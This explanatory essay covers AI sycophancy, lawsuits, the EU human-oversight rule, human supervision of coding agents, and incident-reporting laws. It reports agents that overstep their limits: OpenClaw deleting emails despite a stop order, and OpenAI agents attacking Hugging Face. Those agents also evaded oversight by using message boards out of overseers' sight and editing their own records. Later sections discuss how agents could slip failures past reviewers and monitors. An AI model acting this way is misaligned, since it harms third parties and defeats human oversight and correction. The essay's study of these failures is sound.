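Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Two 2025 studies count against this prediction but don't refute it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where there was a difference. Without those facts it had no clear advantage. Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They paid people to take a quiz while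 a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for a right or wrong answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans even when arguing for wrong answers, which cost the quiz-takers money. But the human persuaders had only a financial incentive and no professional training, and the sums were small. Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

### The protest that brought GPT-4o back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and reported that it had cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% on its own tests. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI restored the more sycophantic model faster than it had withdrawn the April update.

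The comparison is a little unfair, because the version that returned was not the one from April, and people can like a warm chatbot without wanting a dishonest one. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, while others needed time to move their creative work to the new model. But The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style and says some users had become attached to it. A company will find it hard to separate warmth from people-pleasing when its customers value both.

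OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that newer models had better personalities and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates its popularity among people who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying subscribers. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025 would be 500,000 people.

Even then, software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, as OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were making their own replacements. Removing a harmful product from sale is usually enough when the people it harms dislike it, but some of GPT-4o's users sought it out after it was withdrawn from ChatGPT.

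### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that the company blocked conversations when users asked for copyrighted material but chose not to when users discussed self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI published its plans for better safeguards the same day the suit was filed. In court, OpenAI has denied responsibility and argued that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Adam died before the notorious update, so the case concerns GPT-4o in its ordinary form.

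Other suits followed, and in November 2025 lawyers asked California's courts to handle eight of them together. In their petition, they accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to create dependency, through a memory for intimate details, human-like mannerisms and "heightened sycophancy". Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, joined 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Coordination saves much duplicated work, but it delayed the oldest case. The judge now in charge, Ethan Schulman, did not approve the leadership of the plaintiffs' legal team until August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

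The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026. The two sides were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can win by showing that it was defective, but if it is a service, they would have to show that OpenAI was careless. The claim that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths remains an allegation, because neither the coordination order nor the later procedural decisions settle it.

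It will also be difficult to prove. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its users had conversations each week that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that is

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people.

Many of these users would have been in danger even if they had never used ChatGPT, so a death after such a conversation doesn't show that the conversation caused it. But if a chatbot raised the risk for this group even slightly, many people could die without clear proof in any single case that the chatbot was the cause. Courts can read the transcripts, which give them more evidence than they usually have in cases about social media feeds.

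The newest case also suggests that GPT-4o may not be the whole problem. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, from lawyers for some of the families, describes the coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o. But Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. His family alleges that the chatbot romanticised death in its discussions of ancient philosophy.

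A federal lawsuit concerns someone who may have been unable to notice the problem. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and the suit alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In another procedural ruling, the judge refused to pause the case for the state proceedings because he doubted they would resolve it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

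Courts can be much faster when somebody asks for a narrow remedy. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Within about a week, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). She knew that she was in danger and who the user was, but a person who is becoming delusional is unlikely to ask a judge to block their own account.

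Makers of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, have settled five wrongful-death cases, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. Settlements can compensate families and make other firms more careful, but they leave open whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

### Attorneys general and the FTC

State attorneys general began by sending letters. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots. Such letters aren't legally binding, but OpenAI had good reason to listen because it needed both officials to accept its plan to become a more conventional company. That December, dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for tests before release and outside audits.

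Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not, and the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Misleading claims about safety may be easier to prove than the cause of a particular death. The states also don't need users to feel harmed, which matters because users enjoy sycophancy.

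The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. One commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, had pushed for the study partly because the companies' own employees might have warned them that they were doing too little to protect young users. The FTC can demand internal data that no user or journalist could get, such as the results of user trials. But it opened the inquiry under a power meant for broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and such studies are slow. An earlier one, on social media, took almost four years to produce a report. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* covers a separate FTC investigation of AI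 companies, from 2026.

| Event | Time since the rollout began on 24 April 2025 | Effect on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback after public complaints | 5 days | Removed the April version |
| Raine lawsuit | 4 months | None directly |
| FTC inquiry | more than 4 months | None directly |
| Retirement from ChatGPT | almost 10 months | Removed for ChatGPT users |
| Florida's lawsuit | 13 months | None, already retired |

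For the subtler kind of flattery, it makes more sense to count from May 2024, when GPT-4o entered ChatGPT. OpenAI retired the model 21 months later. The lawsuits may have influenced the decision, which OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026, the day before the hearing on joining the cases. But the timing could be a coincidence, and OpenAI gave low usage and better replacements as its reasons.

Newer models have not solved the problem. In October 2026 the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The following month the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that chatbots still tend to flatter users and reinforce their views. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* adds that there is no universal off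 switch for sycophancy. Developers have to adjust rewards and instructions, and users can choose settings that make a chatbot less agreeable, although those who most need these settings may be the least likely to choose them. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

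## The EU's human oversight rule and how well people supervise machines

Nobody who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery had a duty to doubt it. European law will give somebody that duty where AI helps to decide who gets a job or a loan, and in other uses that the EU counts as high-risk. Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to:

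- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anything abnormal
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

A recruiter whose software ranks 200 applicants might need to know that it misjudges foreign qualifications, and must be free to interview the applicant it ranked 150th. Another article requires the recruiter's employer to choose overseers with enough competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people at a distance, such as by face, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities, where a false match can do great harm.

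None of this applies yet. The original deadline for most high-risk uses was August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The article also sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. It requires that people be "enabled" to oversee the system, so a developer could arguably comply by supplying good controls that nobody uses. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) addresses how to check compliance, and *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) repeats an older warning that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell". *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a preprint on the Act, accepts that human oversight is necessary but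 criticises the law's assumptions about human judgement, which psychologists began testing long before the Act existed.

### Why people stop looking

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor the instruments in a flight simulator. Some had a computer that flagged important changes and was very reliable, though not perfect. When it failed to flag a change, these students missed it 41% of the time, while students without the computer missed 3%, according to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), an essay on the history of such failures. Both groups had the same instruments, so people could do the job but did it worse when a machine did most of it. Students with the computer also followed some of its recommendations when reliable instruments contradicted them.

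People's attention fades even when they monitor something without a computer's help. In experiments from 1948 to 1950, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for rare irregular movements, and their detection rate fell steeply within half an hour. Frequent false alarms make this worse. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died. The machine had paused for minor faults so often that its operators were used to pressing the P key to proceed.

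Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle whatever goes wrong. But people kept in practice by doing the routine work, so automating it leaves them less prepared for the difficult situations they still have to handle.

Governments have mostly written their rules without accounting for this evidence. In 2022 Ben Green, a researcher on public policy and technology, reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be allowed to overrule the software, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also thought the policies could do harm, because an agency can justify a flawed algorithm by pointing to the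 official who checks it, and blame that official when it fails. He proposed that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, which Article 14 doesn't require.

### People supervising AI agents

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by use, so its human oversight rule would cover an agent that rejects job applicants but usually not one that writes software. But the best data on supervising agents come from coding agents, because they have many users and record every click.

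Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of these requests, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands.

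Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much better test. The company had 1,053 paid professional testers use the agent in a practice environment. They knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous could run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not vary with the length of the session.

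Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks together would have stopped

(937 + 6) ÷ 1,053 ≈ 89.6%

of the commands, barely more than the monitor's 89.0%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed. They refused six. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people were weakest on the commands where the monitor needed them most.

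Anthropic published these results to justify removing the approval requests by default, and it had a commercial reason to remove them because customers get more done without them. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and someone working on a live database might check more carefully. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety software had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the monitor. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

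Experienced users supervise agents differently from new ones. An Anthropic study from February 2026, summarised by jc-aiwiki, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 or more sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, which may be a better use of their attention. According to the study, which The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reposts, the product asks for every approval by default, so some of the change may only be people adjusting the settings to their taste. People also interrupt agents for many reasons besides danger.

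*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code, found that approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points over time while written comments fell by 22%. Either rubber-stamping or better code could explain both changes. Researchers can distinguish between them only by planting errors, like Anthropic's dangerous commands, for reviewers to catch.

Reviewers may have too much to read. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) describes the company's study of its own staff. By August their agents were working six hours for every hour a person worked, and reading everything the agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees more than half the week. In interactive sessions, the agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for an answer. An employer seeing that figure will want people to answer faster, which probably means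 reading less.

### Following an agent without noticing

A supervisor can at least recognise a dangerous command, but some decisions have no clearly right answer. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such decisions in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* They asked 50 professional analysts to spend about an hour with Claude Code working out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand an advice programme. The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The agent had to argue honestly, and the analysts didn't know it had been given a side.

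The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would have produced 50%. Afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments to justify their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

None of this was a mistake in the usual sense, because either option was reasonable. The agent's lean also had a much smaller effect on the final recommendation, at 17 percentage points, and this effect was not statistically significant. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Still, a misaligned agent could push an analysis in its preferred direction the same way, through choices that each look sensible. Article 14 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but after an hour these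 professionals mostly showed no sign of such awareness.

Noticing a problem isn't always enough either. On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting emails without her approval and carried on when she told it to stop. She had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone, as SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts. Few people are better qualified to supervise an agent, and she had full authority over this one, but she had no working stop button within reach.

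### Does supervising agents erode the skills it needs?

Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society apply her irony to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer".

The argument is that the user of an agent has to get a job done and judge the agent's safety at the same time. The agent produces more than the user can read, so the user takes shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary or assuming the agent will do what its plan says. These shortcuts usually work, but the user then gets less practice in the underlying task and becomes worse at recognising when something is wrong. People who learn a job with an agent from the start may never acquire that skill.

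If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success in training, a tired user who approves a confident summary teaches the model to write more of them, which makes the next approval easier and even less careful. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings had a similar effect on GPT-4o, though those users were rewarding flattery. An agent that learns which details people don't inspect could also learn to leave its failures in those details.

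Each step is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. Anthropic's testers got worse within a single session, and a night's sleep may fix that. A lasting loss of skill is more serious, but the evidence for it comes mainly from older kinds of automation, early studies of people writing essays with chatbots, and developers' accounts of their own work. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility.

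They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent acts, so someone has to follow its whole plan as it unfolds. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem, but explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system more than they should. The third is that well-aligned models won't need oversight. They write that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on the preferences of worn-out users is unlikely to produce them.

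The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that the best systems now surpass their reviewers in knowledge. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts get about 65% right and the leading model about 94%. This gap matters much more for judging a new drug or a proof than for simpler oversight, such as noticing that an agent is about to delete a database, which doesn't take a doctorate.

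In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore an AI system's advice just when it would help them most. He concludes that decision-makers who know they do this should commit in advance to following the system. This may be sensible if the system's only fault is an occasional unintentional error, but if its goals are wrong, the commitment stops the one person who might have objected from doing so.

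### When people do catch errors

The best evidence that human supervisors can catch a machine's errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of software that scores each family's risk. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores the staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

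The staff were trained and were making real decisions. They had also heard or read the report and could look up the family's records, so they didn't depend on the score, whereas Anthropic's testers had little except the command in front of them. Even so, the staff missed some errors, and the faulty software wasn't trying to persuade them.

For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent compared how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lead researcher called its result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. Its final numbers were close enough to the right answer to pass because that fly happened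 to be typical. The team found the mistake when they examined the agent's method.

The same researcher showed how a good display can speed up such checks. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so a plot of both should show two waves moving in opposite directions. A reviewer can see at a glance whether the agent is analysing the right data. But if the agent shifts every label by one video frame, the curves still look normal.

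Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need four things: knowledge of what the system can do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and a chance to intervene in time. Companies tend to offer the last of these, because a pause button is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Their log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, checking it would take

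7,230 ÷ 240 ≈ 30 minutes.

A user without knowledge and a clear view of the system becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented.

The laboratory is only one workplace, and its scientists were there to find the agents' mistakes and had no deadline for using the results. Nobody knows how many mistakes they missed. Passi also co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* with Mitchell and Ghosh, so its agreement with *The Oversight Fallacy* is less independent than it looks. But the hotline, the laboratory and Skitka's students without a computer all suggest that people catch errors when they know the task and can see the evidence for themselves.

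### Sampling and escalation

Article 14 requires oversight measures that fit the system's risks and autonomy. Apart from the special rule on identifying people, this lets an organisation supervise its agents at a higher level instead of spending half an hour on every action they take, which no organisation can do.

One way is to review a random sample. A reviewer who has to approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day has 29 seconds for each, but reviewing a random 2% of them leaves 24 minutes for each, which is long enough to look at the agent's method, as the biologists did. Samples from many agents also reveal things that no user of a single agent can see, such as a slowly rising error rate.

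What sampling loses is the single disaster. The chance of catching at least one of k similar harmful acts, when reviewers sample a share s of all actions, is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

Reviewers who check a random 2% of actions have about a 64% chance of noticing a fault that recurs 50 times, and a 2% chance of noticing one that happens once. They also find faults only after the action has been taken. Sampling therefore suits frequent, reversible mistakes, such as misfiled invoices. It has one advantage against a misaligned agent, because an agent that can't tell which actions will be reviewed can't save its bad behaviour for the others.

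Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing the reviewers as well, by planting known errors in the agent's work. A reviewer who misses several could take a break, change tasks or get more training. They recognise that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

Escalation means software lets routine actions through and sends the rare doubtful case to a person. *How much can you delegate to agents?* (Yoon, 2026) describes an agent at the software company PostHog that approves code changes but passes any containing certain keywords to a human. Yoon would decide how much freedom to give an agent based on whether its work is easy to check and its mistakes are easy to undo. Claude Code's automatic mode returns to manual approval after its monitor blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

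As a made-up example, suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a filter flags nine of them along with 50 harmless ones. A person then reviews 59 actions instead of 10,000, and about one in seven is dangerous instead of one in a thousand. That should make it much easier to stay alert. But no one reviews the tenth dangerous action, and people who only see exceptions gradually forget what normal work looks like. The reviewer also has to act on warnings. Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

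### Managers and accountable executives

Some software teams now supervise agents much as a manager supervises employees. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes a "manager agent" that assigns work to other agents, checks their results and brings a person only the decisions that need human input. Some people may already run hundreds or thousands of agents this way. Security experts interviewed for TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) doubt that having a person approve each action is always suitable at that scale.

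A manager can see how the actions in a project fit together, even when each looks innocent by itself. Many of the actions looked innocent when OpenAI's agents divided up the attack on Hugging Face. A manager can also question whether the work should be done at all. People seem to think harder about plans than about individual requests, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and only 3% of its individual requests. However, they may often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is unsafe.

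The drawback is that managers see less of how the work is carried out. In the fruit fly test, the plan was fine but the agent didn't follow it. Managers also depend on summaries, and if an agent writes them, managers have to trust that agent to be honest. This raises the separate problem of using AI models as supervisors. Distance from the work has been a weakness in human organisations too. DORA, a research programme on software teams, analysed more than 23,000 responses and found that approval by an outside board delayed software changes without making them fail less often.

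Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consider overall accountability more important than having a human in the loop. British banks already work this way. Since 2016, each important area of a bank has had a named senior manager, whom regulators can fine or ban for not taking reasonable steps to prevent a failure.

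A senior manager sees the causes of bad supervision, which the reviewer usually can't change. If each reviewer has 29 seconds per action, an executive can hire more reviewers, drop the productivity target or run fewer agents. Mitchell and colleagues want to separate oversight from any benefit in approving the agent's work, which is also a decision for someone senior. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides some experimental support for holding people accountable. It found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But those people were doing the task themselves, and an executive five levels away from it might respond to the same pressure by demanding more paperwork. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate about the firm's controls without noticing what it left out.

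Accountability of this kind is also slow. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. A regulator did not fine the former chief information officer until April 2023, when it imposed a penalty of £81,620. The threat of such a fine may make executives more careful, but it can't stop an agent that is already deleting files. For such cases, Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent, cancel its passwords or order it to redo its work, and give those people the time and training to do so.

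## Reporting laws, powers to stop and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A company's managers can decide in advance who may stop an agent, but a government must first learn that one needs stopping, and it mostly depends on the company to tell it. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York passed their own reporting laws by the end of that year.

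### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of the largest models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", which can be one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and a person is injured or killed.
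- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

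OpenAI's agents did both of these things when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far less than $1 billion. The rule on deception fits better because some agents altered parts of their own records. OpenAI could still argue that small edits don't show a greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

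This is like requiring airlines to report crashes but not near misses. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous behaviour to appear early, while it is still fairly harmless, but a regulator who hears only about disasters won't learn of it at that stage.

SB 53 does apply to a developer's internal use of its models. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and using a model as well as releasing it, and incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use about every three months. Smaller developers covered by the law must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for those that don't.

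New York's RAISE Act uses essentially the same definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar law in Illinois takes effect at about the same time.

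The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". The definition, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It gives no figure for serious harm to property, so the threshold could be far below $1 billion. The European Commission has said cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance isn't binding.

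Lawyers disagree about whether the EU reporting duty covers internal tests. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the duty probably didn't apply to the attack, because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, think OpenAI did have to report the attack but that future incidents may not be covered.

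Whether the models had been released may matter here. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved in July, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe. A company that tested only unreleased models would have a stronger case for reporting nothing, even though it may switch off safeguards in those tests.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
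|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | "without undue delay" |
| Internal tests | Covered | Covered | Disputed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since 2 August 2026 |

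New York's penalties were originally going to be ten times as high, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### What the deadlines would have changed in July

If all these rules had applied in July 2026 and the agents' behaviour had counted as an incident, the deadline for each report would have depended on when OpenAI was considered to have known about it. That could have been 27 June, when its on-call staff found that agents were using an internal service as a message board, or 20 July, when it learned that they had attacked Hugging Face. The AI Act doesn't give a number of days, but a code of practice that OpenAI has signed allows five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

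| Rule | Due if the clock started on 27 June | Due if it started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| EU code, 5 days | 2 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

A report on 30 June would have come 11 days before the break-in, but no law would have required one because the agents had not yet seriously harmed anyone. By 20 July there was clearly something to report, but the attack had been over for a week. OpenAI went public the next day, well within every deadline. Shortening California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would have made no difference, but a duty to report near misses might have.

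Reporting deadlines also depend on the event that starts them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares New York's 72-hour deadline, which runs from the developer's "determination" of an incident, with California's 15-day deadline, which runs from its discovery. A company could delay the start of New York's deadline by investigating for longer before determining that an incident occurred.

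Authorities heard about the attack fairly quickly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* (2026), a European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI also filed a report in California, because SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law.

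Other incidents took much longer to become public. In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. The public learned of this only in September, from independent security researchers, who said the agents had also tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the attempted exploit. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report with the EU on this incident or on another in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board.

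Fischer and Presta describe two more delays. OpenAI took a month to tell the government after discovering that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and then wrote to a general inbox for the public. It later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation. The incident OpenAI reported fastest was one that the victim had already made public. Google took nearly two months to reveal that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

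Companies may not report incidents because they fear the consequences, so the Commission makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports easier to file. They would also extend the duty to report along the whole supply chain, because the developer of an openly available model can't see what other people's copies are doing. They think rules based on the computing power used to train a model are badly suited to agents, whose danger depends more on their autonomy and tools.

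### Who could have ordered a halt?

No public authority seems to have had a power it could readily have used to stop OpenAI's test in July 2026. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and can pass them on, and the attorney general can sue for a penalty, but neither can order a company to stop a test. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can face it.

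California's attorney general could have asked a court for an emergency order under other laws. Courts can act within days, as one did when it kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked. But in July, even Hugging Face didn't know whose agents it was fighting.

The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August, three weeks after the attack began. It can demand information and order corrective measures, and the Act allows the Commission to have a model withdrawn from the European market. Withdrawal is a strong power over a commercial product, but it wouldn't necessarily end a test that a company runs on its own computers with a model that isn't for sale.

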